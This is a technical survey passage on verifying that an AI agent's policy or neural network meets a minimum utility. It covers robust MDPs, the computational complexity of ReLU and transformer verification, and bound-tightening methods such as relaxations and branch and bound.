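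Verification can still be easy when the set of environments is enormous. If each setting affects only what happens in one state, a verifier can handle the settings one at a time, even when they are continuous.

### Nature chooses state by state

A robust MDP replaces the list with a set of possible transition probabilities, called the uncertainty set. This set is often a range around estimates from data. If there is a 95% chance that the range contains the true probabilities, a minimum utility proved for the whole range has at least a 95% chance of holding in reality. Researchers describe the worst case as the choice of an opponent called nature, who knows the policy and picks the worst member of the set.

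The uncertainty set is rectangular if nature can choose separately for each state, so that its choice in one state never limits its choice in another. (A stricter version lets nature choose separately for each pair of state and action.)

Suppose a machine is either working or broken, and the agent's policy is already fixed. A working machine earns 1 per step and breaks with probability p, somewhere between 0.1 and 0.2. A broken machine earns nothing and returns to service with probability q, somewhere between 0.5 and 0.8. With γ = 0.9,

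V(working) = 1 + 0.9 [(1 − p) V(working) + p V(broken)]

V(broken) = 0.9 [q V(working) + (1 − q) V(broken)].

A working machine is worth more than a broken one whatever p and q are, so a higher p in the working state and a lower q in the broken state both reduce utility. A rectangular set allows the highest p together with the lowest q, so the worst case is p = 0.2 and q = 0.5, and V(working) is about 7.53.

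In bigger problems nobody knows in advance which states are worth more, but we can find out with dynamic programming. It starts from any guess at V, minimises the right-hand side of each equation separately over nature's options in that state, and takes the results as the next guess. Each round multiplies the error by at most γ. Minimising separately is valid because the worst choices for each state can all occur together. Grand-Clément explains this by treating nature's problem as an ordinary MDP, which is easy to solve. Nature's actions are the allowed probabilities, and its reward is the negative of the agent's.

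Rectangularity also makes the existence problem easy. Li and colleagues cite a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a policy arbitrarily close to the best one when the rectangular set is described by linear and convex quadratic constraints. An infinite set of environments can therefore be easier to handle than a list of two environments.

Adding the environments that lie between those on a list can make a minimum utility harder to guarantee. In the repeated two-door game, let p be the probability that the first action leads to the good state. The list contained only p = 0 and p = 1. If p can take any value from 0 to 1, the worst case is p = 1/2, where the agent learns nothing from what it sees. The best guaranteed return then falls from 4.29 to 2.37, so no policy can guarantee a return of 4, although one could with the original list.

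### When one parameter governs several states

Now suppose the machine's make is unknown, and makes that break more often are also easier to repair. A single number t between 0 and 1 sets both the probability of breaking, p = 0.1 + 0.1t, and the probability of repair, q = 0.5 + 0.3t. The return would be lowest with t = 1 in the working state and t = 0 in the broken one, but t must be the same in both. The true worst case for a machine that starts in working order is t = 1, with a return of 8.2.

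If the floor is 8, the agent passes. A verifier that lets p and q vary independently would compute a lower bound of 7.53 and fail to certify the agent, because the rectangular set is a relaxation that includes pairs of p and q the real set excludes.

With one shared parameter, a computer can scan the values of t. With many shared constraints, there is probably no efficient method. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved in 2013 that it is strongly NP-hard to decide whether the worst-case cost of one fixed memoryless policy exceeds a given value, even if linear inequalities describe the uncertainty. ("Strongly" means that the problem stays hard when all the numbers in it are small.) Li and colleagues point out that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can approximate the worst case to within ε in time polynomial in the size of the problem and the number of digits of accuracy.

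Grand-Clément proves the NP-hardness using the Hamiltonian cycle problem, in an argument adapted from Joel Goh and coauthors. The problem is to decide whether a network of N points has a tour along its one-way links that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. Each point becomes a state. The agent has only one action, and it gets a reward of 1 whenever it is at the starting point and 0 elsewhere. Nature chooses the probability of following each link. As usual, the probabilities of the links out of each point must sum to 1, but here the probabilities of the links into each point must also sum to 1. This second condition makes nature's choice at one state depend on its choices at others, so the set of allowed probabilities isn't rectangular.

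Nature minimizes the agent's discounted return by keeping the agent away from the starting point for as long as possible. Under the condition on incoming links, the average time between visits is at most N steps. Varying the time around that average cannot lower the return further, because with discounting an early visit raises the return more than an equally late one lowers it. The return is therefore at least 1/(1 − γᴺ), and it equals this value only if every trip takes exactly N steps.

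If the network has a tour, nature reaches the bound by sending the agent round it. Conversely, suppose that nature reaches the bound by choosing links at random. By a theorem of Birkhoff, any such random choice is a mixture of deterministic routings, in which each point leads to one next point and no two points lead to the same one. In each routing, the loop through the starting point must have length N, since a shorter loop would sometimes bring the agent back early. That loop is a tour, so a method for computing the worst-case return would also solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem. For four points and γ = 0.9, the return is 2.91 if there is a tour and 5.26 if the only loop through the starting point goes to one neighbour and back.

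The agent in this construction makes no decisions, so all the difficulty comes from the environment set. Describing the set takes only two equations per point, but for N = 20 it can have more than 10¹⁸ corners, one for each deterministic routing. Suilen mentions a similar obstacle for parametric MDPs, whose probabilities depend on shared parameters. Deciding whether a memoryless deterministic policy is robust in these MDPs is hard both for ∃ℝ and for its complement.

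*Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) proves that rectangular sets are the only uncertainty sets that allow dynamic programming for all rewards. So in general, a set can't link the states and still allow dynamic programming. A few other sets work if rewards don't depend on the next state, but then some rectangular set gives exactly the same answers.

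This is inconvenient because the sets statisticians would like to use are often not rectangular. According to Li and colleagues, with plenty of data, the smallest confidence regions for the transition probabilities are ellipsoids that link the probabilities of different states. They offer a randomised search that finds the true worst case but is inefficient, and a faster method with an error bound that grows with a measure of how far the set is from rectangular. That bound is the important part for certification, because it limits how much worse the true worst case could be than the one the faster method finds.

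### Choosing among policies that pass

Many policies may guarantee the same minimum utility, and even asking for the highest possible worst case can leave ties. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a two-state example. The agent starts in a state with no reward and wants to reach one that pays 1 per step. Its first action gets it there with probability ξ and its second with probability 2ξ, where ξ can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. In the worst case ξ is 0, so the agent never leaves the first state and every policy has a return of 0. For any other ξ, the second action is better. At ξ = 0.25, with γ = 0.9, always choosing the second action gives a return of 4.5, compared with 2.9 for the first.

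Abate and colleagues call a policy best-effort if no other policy does at least as well in every environment of the set and strictly better in at least one. They prove that, for rectangular sets, some policy is always both best-effort and optimal in the worst case, and their algorithm finds one with little more computation than ordinary robust dynamic programming. The guaranteed minimum stays the same, but the agent also uses easy opportunities when the environment is more favorable than the worst case, such as when a drone flies in wind that isn't the most likely to crash it.

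### When there is only data

So far, the description of the environments was complete and computing time was scarce. Often data is scarce instead. *A Hierarchy of Policy Learning Problems* (Bastani, Bastani and Chen, 2026) studies how much data each question needs for a one-step decision. There are k types of people and two treatments. The average outcome for each type under each treatment is unknown, and the data contain n noisy outcomes for every combination of type and treatment. A policy assigns a treatment to each type, and its value is the expected outcome averaged over all types.

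The baselines are to give everyone the first treatment or everyone the second. An improving policy may leave some types undecided. It has to beat each baseline when the undecided types get that baseline's treatment. Bastani and colleagues then define three problems:

- Policy existence: decide whether there is an improving policy.
- Improving policy: output one, or report that there is none.
- Optimal policy: output a policy with the highest possible value.

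An algorithm may decline to answer, but the chance that it gives a wrong answer must be at most δ, whatever the true averages are. Its sample complexity is the smallest n for which it also declines with probability at most δ. The option to decline matters because otherwise an algorithm could output an improving policy by luck, without evidence that it was one.

The problems are listed in ascending order of the data they need. An optimal policy is also an improving one unless it treats everyone alike, in which case no improving policy exists. Finding an improving policy also proves that one exists.

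Finding the optimal policy is strictly harder than finding an improving one. If the better treatment beats the other by at least d for every type, and σ bounds the noise in one measured difference, then 8σ² log(2k/δ)/d² outcomes per combination are enough to find the optimal policy. For σ = 1, d = 0.5, 100 types and δ = 5%, that is 266. But if the treatments are equally good for even one type, no amount of data is enough, because the algorithm can never determine which to assign. An improving policy only requires that, for each treatment, at least one type clearly does better on it.

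Detecting that an improving policy exists can be easier than finding one. Suppose the second treatment harms most types and helps a few, and there is only one noisy measurement for each combination of type and treatment. Nobody can tell which types the treatment helps. But if it helped none, the positive differences in the data would come from noise alone, and their total size would be predictable. An algorithm can divide each positive difference by its noise, square the results and add them up. If the sum exceeds the amount expected from noise by enough, the algorithm can conclude that the treatment helps at least one type.

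Bastani and colleagues construct a family of cases in which, once k is large enough, n = 1 is enough to determine whether an improving policy exists, but the number of samples needed to find one grows at least like k^(ε/2), for a constant ε below 1/8. This growth is very slow, since a million times as many types raises the bound by a factor of less than 2.4. The proof covers only monotone algorithms. If such an algorithm assigns the second treatment to one type, it must assign it to every type whose measured benefit, relative to its noise, is at least as large. This rule is natural, and the proof depends on it, because the types with the best measurements include some that are harmed by the second treatment and measured well only by chance, and giving it to them cancels the gain. The proof leaves open whether an algorithm that breaks the rule could close the gap between detecting and finding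 an improving policy.

The benchmark throughout is average value, so an improving policy can give some types the wrong treatment as long as the others gain more. It may therefore fall below a floor that every type has to meet. Pooling the data makes it easy to establish here that an improving policy exists, but it doesn't help with such a floor, because one badly treated type among a million would barely change the total.

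## How hard is it to verify a neural network?

Checking that a policy never falls below a minimum utility takes polynomial time when the policy is a table and has to work in only a short list of environments. A neural network usually has to meet the minimum over a continuous range of inputs, which makes checking hard even if the network runs only once, with no randomness and no later steps.

### Reachability and verification

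Most proofs start from the reachability problem. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) defines this as deciding whether a ReLU network maps any input that satisfies one set of linear inequalities to an output that satisfies another. For a utility floor, the network computes U, and the second set describes the forbidden outputs, those below τ. If the network can reach one of them, the agent falls below the floor for at least one allowed input.

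Verification is the problem of deciding whether every allowed input has a utility of at least τ. Its complement, reachability, is the problem of deciding whether some allowed input has a utility below τ. Reachability is NP-complete, so verification is coNP-complete. Swapping "yes" and "no" turns an algorithm for either problem into one for the other, so the two take equally long.

A network that falls below its floor has a short proof of failure. But if NP and coNP differ, as most complexity theorists believe, then for any certificate format that a computer can check quickly, the certificates for some networks that meet their floor grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the network.

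### Why a failure has a short proof

The natural way to prove that a network fails is to give an input on which it fails. Guy Katz and coauthors, who published the first NP-completeness proof in 2017, argued that one can guess an input, run the network and check the output. But the inputs are real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits, and the argument doesn't show that every failing network has a failing input short enough to write down.

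Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, closed the gap by guessing which ReLUs are on instead. A ReLU with input z and output v is on if z ≥ 0 and v = z, and off if z ≤ 0 and v = 0. Linear programming, which optimises a linear function under linear constraints, can then find the lowest utility for that choice of on and off ReLUs in polynomial time.

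The running example, U(x) = 1 − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) + 4·ReLU(x − 0.6), has four patterns. Three of them correspond to the three pieces of U, and no input produces the fourth, which would need x ≤ 0.5 and x ≥ 0.6 at once. Solving the linear program for the pattern with only the first unit on gives U's minimum, 0.8. For a floor of 0.85, "first on, second off" is therefore a complete proof of failure, and it takes two bits to write down.

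It also follows that a short failing input exists after all. If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one whose length is polynomial in the program's length. So Katz and coauthors' claim was true, but their proof lacked this step.

A network with k ReLUs has 2ᵏ patterns. If k has a fixed limit, a verifier can try them all in polynomial time, as Sälzer and Lange point out. Twenty ReLUs need about a million linear programs, and each further ReLU doubles the number. (Practical verifiers try to settle most ReLUs without guessing.)

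### Turning a formula into a network

To prove that reachability is NP-hard, it is enough to translate one NP-complete problem into it. The usual choice is 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula joins clauses with "and", and each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false makes every clause true. Sälzer and Lange's example, with the variables renamed, is

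(a or b or c) and (not a or b or not c) and (not b or c or d).

The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The rest of the network is made of small components called gadgets.

Each variable has a gadget that penalises fractions. It computes

1/2 − ReLU(1/2 − x) − ReLU(x − 1/2),

which is the distance from x to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. The result is 0 at both ends and rises to 1/2 in the middle.

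Each clause has a gadget that computes a penalty, ReLU(1 − s), where s is the sum of the clause's three entries. A plain variable adds x to the sum and a negated one adds 1 − x. If all inputs are 0 or 1, the penalty is 0 for a true clause, whose sum is at least 1, and 1 for a false clause, whose sum is 0.

The utility U is the sum of all the gadgets. (Sälzer and Lange's network computes −U plus a constant.) In the example, the three clause gadgets simplify to ReLU(1 − a − b − c), ReLU(a + c − b − 1) and ReLU(b − c − d).

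| a, b, c, d | Variable gadgets | Clause gadgets | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 (first clause false) | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 (third clause false) | 1 |
| 0, 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is a solution because every clause holds when a and c are false and b and d are true. In general, U is 0 for every solution of the formula.

If the formula has no solution and each clause contains three different variables, U is at least 1 everywhere. Rounding each coordinate of any input to 0 or 1 leaves some clause false, so that clause's three entries become 0. Before rounding, each entry equaled the distance its variable moved. If these three distances add up to r, the variable gadgets add at least r to U and the clause gadget adds at least 1 − r, so U is at least 1.

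The network therefore meets a floor of 1 exactly when the formula has no solution. It has two ReLUs per variable and one per clause, so a computer can build it quickly. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would let us solve 3-SAT quickly and, through 3-SAT, every problem in NP.

Katz and coauthors' proof had the same outline, but their variable gadget didn't work. It computed ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1) for a small ε, and they claimed that the result lies between 0 and ε only if x is within ε of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange noticed that x = 2ε gives 0. In fact, every x between 0 and 1 gives a result between 0 and ε, so the gadget doesn't force x to be close to 0 or 1.

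This can make the translation give wrong answers. For example, a formula can contain all eight clauses formed from three variables by negating any subset of them. Any assignment makes exactly one of these clauses false, so the formula has no solution. But if all three inputs are 1/2, every clause has a sum of 3/2 and counts as true. The repaired gadget gives the same input a penalty of 3/2, and the network correctly meets its floor of 1. Sälzer and Lange saw no reason to doubt the theorem itself, and Katz and coauthors repaired the gadget differently in a longer version of their paper.

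### How little is needed for hardness

The 3-SAT network has only one hidden layer and one output, so verification is hard even for shallow networks. Sälzer and Lange prove that reachability also remains NP-hard when weights and biases take only three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number.

Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, show that the choice of inputs isn't the source of the difficulty. They translate a problem about graphs. The links between n points carry weights, some positive and some negative, and the question is whether one can divide the points into two groups so that the weights of the links between the groups add up to more than zero. The network has one input per point and computes

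φ(x) = Σ w(i, j) · |xᵢ − xⱼ|,

where w(i, j) is the weight of the link between points i and j. Each absolute value takes two ReLUs, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). If the inputs are 0 for one group and 1 for the other, only the links between the groups count.

Suppose the weights between three points p, q and r are 2 for p–q, −1 for q–r and −3 for p–r. Separating q from the others gives 2 − 1 = 1, so φ is positive at (0, 1, 0). Froese and colleagues prove that if φ is positive anywhere, it is positive for some division of the points into two groups. Deciding whether φ ever exceeds zero is therefore NP-hard, and deciding whether −φ never falls below zero is coNP-hard.

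This network has no biases, so halving all its inputs halves its output. If it fails anywhere, it fails arbitrarily close to the origin, and adding biases can shift these failures close to any other point. Verification is therefore coNP-hard for every threshold and for every input set that contains an open region, however small. Proving a guarantee for only a tiny neighbourhood of one camera image has the same worst-case complexity.

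The number of inputs does matter for such shallow networks. With d inputs and m hidden units, Froese and colleagues' algorithm examines at most 2mᵈ⁻¹ directions, so their problem takes polynomial time for any fixed d. But deeper networks can be hard to verify even with a single input between 0 and 1. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that reachability is NP-complete for such networks with only four units in each layer, as long as there can be many layers.

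With one input, the whole assignment has to fit into one number. Bournez and colleagues write it in base 4, using the digit 1 for true and 3 for false. For example, "true, false, true" becomes 1/4 + 3/16 + 1/64 = 29/64. The network reads one digit at a time and evaluates the clauses as it goes, so its depth grows with the formula while its width stays the same.

A ReLU network can only compute continuous functions, so it can't read the first bit of an ordinary binary number, which jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2. In base 4 with only the digits 1 and 3, numbers that start with a 1 lie between 1/4 and 1/2, and those that start with a 3 lie between 3/4 and 1. The function that reads the first digit can then change gradually between 1/2 and 3/4.

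Most numbers between 0 and 1 don't encode an assignment, and the network has to reject them. To do this, Bournez and colleagues repeat a small gadget n times, once per digit. Its final output, the error, is zero only when x is very close to one of the 2ⁿ codes. The width of four includes one unit that carries this error to the end of the network.

| Units per layer | Any input from 0 to 1 | Only the 2ⁿ codes as inputs |
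|---|---|---|
| 1 | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| 2 | open | open |
| 3 | open | NP-complete |
| 4 | NP-complete | NP-complete |

At width 1, the output can only rise or only fall as the input grows, so the lowest utility is at one end of the interval.

### Approximate answers

Estimating the worst case, rather than computing it exactly, is also hard. The 3-SAT network's lowest utility is 0 if the formula has a solution and at least 1 if it doesn't, so an estimate that was always within 0.4 of the truth would reveal whether the formula has a solution. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee such an estimate for all ReLU networks unless P = NP.

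For classifiers, a common measure of safety is the minimum adversarial distortion, the smallest change to an input that changes its label. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, prove that it is hard to approximate within a guaranteed ratio. Their proof builds on set cover, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible from a collection so that together they contain all n elements. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a cover within a factor of about ln n of the smallest, and ln n is roughly 7 for a thousand elements. By translating set cover problems into networks, they show that a similar limit applies to networks with any number of layers. A fast verifier can still certify a distance within which the label never changes, but it can't guarantee for every network that this distance is close to the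 largest safe one.

Computing an exact failure probability is no easier. Bournez and colleagues show that, for width-3 networks, counting how many of the 2ⁿ codes give an output of zero is complete for #P, the class of problems of counting the solutions to an NP problem. If a zero means failure and all codes are equally likely, the failure probability is this count divided by 2ⁿ.

### Rounded numbers and smooth units

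These results assume exact arithmetic with fractions, but deployed networks round their numbers. Quantised networks round most coarsely, because they store each weight and intermediate value in a few bits. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) proves that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard. The theorem assumes that the requirement on the outputs can be a formula in bit-vector logic, which describes operations on strings of bits.

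A utility floor is a much simpler requirement, a single linear inequality. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) shows that for linear requirements, the search for a failing input stays in NP. So in terms of complexity classes, verifying a floor is no harder for the rounded network than for its idealised version. This is good news because Szász and colleagues' attacks exploit the difference between the two. For bit-vector requirements, the same paper proves that PSPACE is also enough if the network uses fixed-point numbers, or floating-point numbers with a limited exponent. With general floating-point numbers, verifying bit-vector requirements may be even harder.

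The sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) are smooth units that involve the exponential function, so fixing a pattern no longer leaves a linear program. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) consider networks that may combine these two with ReLUs and a logarithmic variant of the ReLU. They prove that there is an algorithm that verifies all such networks exactly if and only if there is one that decides all statements about real numbers that involve addition, multiplication, order and the exponential function. Alfred Tarski asked in the 1950s whether such a decision algorithm exists. The question is still open, so nobody knows whether exact verification of these networks is decidable.

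The extra difficulty disappears if small errors are acceptable. Isac and colleagues cite a result that reachability is NP-complete if the answer may be wrong when the highest output is within ε of the threshold. An agent that clears a utility floor by a wide enough margin is therefore no harder to certify, in terms of complexity class, than a ReLU network. Only agents whose worst-case utility is almost exactly τ remain undecided. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) prove a similar result for networks with six units per layer and any of the usual smooth activations. In their version, an algorithm has to be right only if some output comes within δ of the forbidden region or every output stays more than 2δ away from it.

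### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind language models, read a sequence of symbols. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every position use information from other positions, weighted by scores that the network computes. How hard a transformer is to verify depends largely on whether the sequence can be arbitrarily long and how precise the arithmetic is.

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, ask whether any input makes a given transformer encoder accept. This is undecidable for encoders as usually defined in research on their expressive power. It is decidable for encoders with fixed-width arithmetic, but they find that it is NEXP-hard in some settings and in NEXP in others.

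Later results narrow down what makes the problem undecidable. Two layers are enough to make it undecidable if attention uses softmax (the standard formula, which gives every position some weight), inputs can have any length, and the transformer has neither position markers nor masking, which hides later symbols from earlier ones. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) attributes this result to Sälzer and coauthors and notes that the one-layer case is open. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) reports that verification is also undecidable for softmax attention when precision is finite but has no fixed limit.

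The same paper considers a simpler type of attention, where each position attends only to the single position with the highest score. It proves that deciding whether two such transformers accept exactly the same inputs is EXPSPACE-complete. The problem is therefore decidable, but it is as hard as any problem solvable with exponential memory.

A deployed language model takes a limited number of symbols as input and uses fixed precision, so none of the undecidability results applies to a single pass through it. The theorem closest to this case is in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*. It covers transformers with finite arithmetic, a bounded set of inputs, and two attention layers with one head each, where each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. Deciding whether such a transformer avoids a given output on all its inputs is coNP-complete, as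 it is for ReLU networks.

### Networks that run for many steps

Most agents act repeatedly. For example, a cruise control might read its speed and the distance to the car ahead ten times per second, adjusting the throttle each time. Each adjustment changes the speed and distance it reads next. If the car's motion can also be written with ReLUs, one step of the closed loop is a single ReLU network N that turns the current state into the next one. Starting from state x, the state after k steps is N(N(…N(x)…)), with N applied k times. An hour's drive takes 36,000 steps.

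In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez and colleagues study this kind of repetition for networks with four units per layer and a state of four numbers between 0 and 1. They ask whether some starting state in a given region leads to a forbidden region within T steps. How hard this is to decide depends on how one writes T.

In unary, one writes a number as that many marks, so 36,000 takes 36,000 marks. In binary, it takes only 16 digits. Complexity theory measures time against the length of the problem's description. With a bound in unary, an algorithm that simulates all T steps takes polynomial time, because the description is itself at least T marks long. With a bound in binary, the number of steps can be exponential in the length of the description. (Stewart's run length b, whose value counts towards the size of the problem, is effectively a unary bound.)

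Bournez and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete if T is in unary, NEXP-complete if T is in binary, and undecidable if there is no bound. The unary case is the same as checking one very deep network, since one can stack T copies of N. In the binary case, that stack would be exponentially deep, and the problem is provably infeasible in general, whether or not P equals NP, because NEXP is known to be larger than P.

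The proof uses the network to simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which has a finite set of internal states and reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. One of the network's four numbers stores the tape to the left of the machine's current position, and another stores the machine's state and the rest of the tape. Both use the base-4 code with digits 1 and 3, so moving along the tape amounts to multiplying one number by 4 and dividing the other by 4. A third number is working space.

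Earlier work by Bournez and others needed only these three numbers, but it applied only to starting states that encode a tape. A verifier has to consider every starting state in a region, and most of them don't encode a tape. A ReLU network can't convert them all to valid codes first, because a continuous function from a connected region to the set of codes must send every point to the same code. Bournez and colleagues therefore use the fourth number as a warning flag, which starts at zero, becomes positive as soon as the machine reads an invalid digit and stays positive. The forbidden region contains only states in which the machine has accepted and the flag is still zero, so an invalid starting state can't cause a false alarm.

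Without a bound on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable even for a single known starting state. Running the loop will eventually reveal a failure if there is one, but a billion steps without a failure don't rule out a later one. No sound type of certificate can cover every safe loop. If one did, a computer could run the loop while searching through all possible certificates. Either the run would reach a failure or the search would find a certificate, so the problem would be decidable.

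Akintunde and colleagues had proved undecidability for ReLU agents in their environments. The new result shows that four units per layer are enough for undecidability, so a narrower network is unlikely to help. Bournez and colleagues conclude that verification gets harder as the number of layers or steps grows, but not as the width grows. They add that a worst-case result can't by itself explain how verifiers perform on trained networks.

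The undecidability depends on numbers with unlimited precision, because they must store a tape that can grow without limit. If a controller stores its state in four 64-bit numbers, the loop has at most 2²⁵⁶ states and must eventually fail or repeat a state. Its safety is then decidable in principle, but simulating that many steps is infeasible.

The construction also relies on a loop that magnifies small differences, because each move along the tape multiplies a number by 4. A good controller usually makes small disturbances die out instead. Bournez and colleagues believe, but haven't proved, that verification over many steps is easier for loops that never increase the distance between two states, because such loops can't read out one digit after another.

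## How do verification programs prove a lower bound?

Verifying a ReLU network is coNP-complete, but a program can still prove a minimum utility for a particular network. It only needs a lower bound, a number that the utility never falls below, and not the agent's exact worst case. The agent passes if this bound is at least τ. Verifiers usually start with a bound that is quick to compute and tighten it only if it is below τ.

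### Intervals

Interval propagation is the method that needs the least computation. It replaces every number in the network with a range and calculates the range of each result from the ranges of its inputs.

In the running example, U(x) = 1 − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) + 4·ReLU(x − 0.6) and x lies between 0 and 1. So x − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and the first unit's output v₁ lies between 0 and 0.5. Likewise, x − 0.6 lies between −0.6 and 0.4, and the second unit's output v₂ lies between 0 and 0.4. The utility 1 − 2v₁ + 4v₂ is lowest when v₁ is at its highest and v₂ is at its lowest, so the lower bound is 1 − 2(0.5) + 4(0) = 0.

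This bound is correct but far below the true minimum of 0.8. The first unit outputs 0.5 only at x = 1, and the second outputs 0 only when x is at most 0.6, so these outputs can't occur together. The method doesn't rule out this combination because it ignores that both units have the same input x. In a deep network the bound gets looser with every layer, because each layer's ranges are computed from ranges that are already too wide.

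With a floor of 0.7 and a lower bound of 0, the verifier has to return "unknown". It has shown only that the utility is never below 0, and it can't return "false" because it hasn't found any x at which the utility is below 0.7.

### The triangle relaxation

A better bound keeps track of how each unit's output depends on its input. Suppose the verifier has worked out that a ReLU's input z lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the unit is always on, and if u is at most 0, it is always off. In both cases the unit is exactly linear. Otherwise its graph has a crease at zero, and the relaxation allows any output v that satisfies

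v ≥ 0, v ≥ z and v ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

These inequalities describe a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The actual graph is the two lower sides. Since all three inequalities are linear, linear programming can find the lowest utility they allow.

For the first unit in the example, l = −0.5 and u = 0.5, so the upper side of the triangle is v₁ ≤ 0.5x. The second unit's output is at least max(0, x − 0.6). The relaxed utility is therefore never lower than

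1 − x + 4·max(0, x − 0.6),

which has its minimum at x = 0.6, where it equals 0.4. That is a big improvement on 0, but it still doesn't clear the floor of 0.7.

The linear program also gives the point where this minimum occurs, and the verifier can check it by running the network there. At x = 0.6, the relaxation allows the first unit to output 0.3, but the real unit outputs 0.1 and the real utility is 0.8, so the apparent failure comes from the relaxation. If the real utility had been below 0.7, x = 0.6 would have been a counterexample and the verifier could have returned "false".

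### Branch and bound

When a bound is too low to prove the minimum utility, the verifier can split the problem into cases and bound each one separately, a method called branch and bound. The verifier sets aside every case whose lower bound meets the minimum and splits the others again.

Suppose it splits the example at x = 0.5. On the left half, both units are off and the utility is exactly 1. On the right half, the first unit is on, so v₁ is exactly x − 0.5, and the relaxed utility is at least

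2 − 2x + 4·max(0, x − 0.6).

The minimum is 0.8, again at x = 0.6. The minimum on each half is above the floor, so the verifier returns "true". The bound now equals the true minimum, because the upper side of the first unit's triangle was the only source of error and the split removed it.

Splitting at x = 0.5 is the same as splitting on whether the first unit is on or off. Verifiers for larger networks also split by cutting an input's range or by fixing a unit's status. Once every unit's status is fixed, nothing is left to relax, so branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks, at least in exact arithmetic.

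The drawback of splitting is that it can require a very large number of cases. Suppose a route has 60 sections, each with its own wetness, and the agent's utility is the average of U over all of them. The true minimum is still 0.8. The triangle relaxation gives a lower bound of 0.4 for each section whose units the verifier has not split yet, and at most 1 for each section where it has. To raise the average bound to 0.7, the verifier must split at least 30 sections in every case it closes. Each split doubles the number of cases, so the verifier needs at least 2³⁰ cases, or more than a billion.

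In this example, a person would notice that the sections don't interact and would check only one. A trained network usually mixes its inputs in every layer, so there is no such shortcut.

### Looking at several units together

The triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u (a region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points). So any convex relaxation that treats each unit separately, using only its input range, is at least as loose. In the running example, such a method can't prove a lower bound above 0.4 without splitting.

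A multi-neuron relaxation adds constraints that link the outputs of several units. The two units in the example start to rise 0.1 apart and then rise at the same rate, so v₁ − v₂ is never more than 0.1. With this constraint,

U = 1 − 2v₁ + 4v₂ ≥ 1 − 2(v₂ + 0.1) + 4v₂ = 0.8 + 2v₂ ≥ 0.8.

One extra inequality gives the exact minimum without a split. In the 60-section example, 60 such inequalities do the work of a billion cases.

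Finding useful constraints takes effort, though. A layer of 1,000 units has almost 500,000 pairs, and many more groups of three or four. A verifier that considered all the units of a single-layer network together would always find the exact minimum, but it may need exponentially many inequalities to describe the values they can take together. Some difficulty of this kind is unavoidable, because verification is hard even for networks with one hidden layer.

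### Solvers and bound propagation

Since 2020, researchers have compared their verifiers in an annual competition called VNN-COMP. The competing tools differ mainly in how they compute bounds and organise the cases.

One family uses general-purpose solvers. Mixed-integer programming is linear programming in which some variables must be whole numbers. It gives each undecided ReLU a variable δ that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off, with the constraints

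v ≥ 0, v ≥ z, v ≤ uδ and v ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

These constraints force v = z when δ = 1 and v = 0 when δ = 0. If δ can take any value between 0 and 1, they describe exactly the triangle. A solver can therefore start from the triangle relaxation and branch on δ.

Other tools borrow from satisfiability solvers, which search for assignments that make a logical formula true. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool called NeuralSAT that combines such a search with bounds on the network. It uses conflict-driven clause learning, which adds a new rule each time the search reaches a contradiction. In the running example, the second unit is never on while the first is off. A solver that tries this combination once can record that it is impossible and skip every later case that contains it. In a network with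 many units, one short rule can remove a large part of the search.

Bound propagation avoids calling a solver for every case. It works backwards from the output and replaces each ReLU with a single straight line above or below its graph. The result is a linear function of the inputs, and the minimum of a linear function over a box is easy to read off. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 lies below the ReLU. If the verifier uses such a line for the second unit, the bound becomes

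U ≥ 1 − x + 4α(x − 0.6).

With α = 0, the minimum over x from 0 to 1 is 0, no better than intervals. With α = 1, it drops to −1.4. With α = 1/4, x cancels out and the bound is 0.4, the same as the triangle's. The bound depends heavily on the slope, so the verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent, repeatedly changing them in the direction that raises the bound. On the right half after the split, α = 1/2 gives 0.8.

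The α in α,β-CROWN refers to these slopes, and the β refers to a method for including the split constraints in the same calculation. The tool also adds cutting planes, extra inequalities like v₁ − v₂ ≤ 0.1 that remove part of the relaxed region. These calculations are mostly matrix arithmetic, so a graphics processor can bound many cases at once. For smaller networks, the tool can also pass the problem to a mixed-integer solver.

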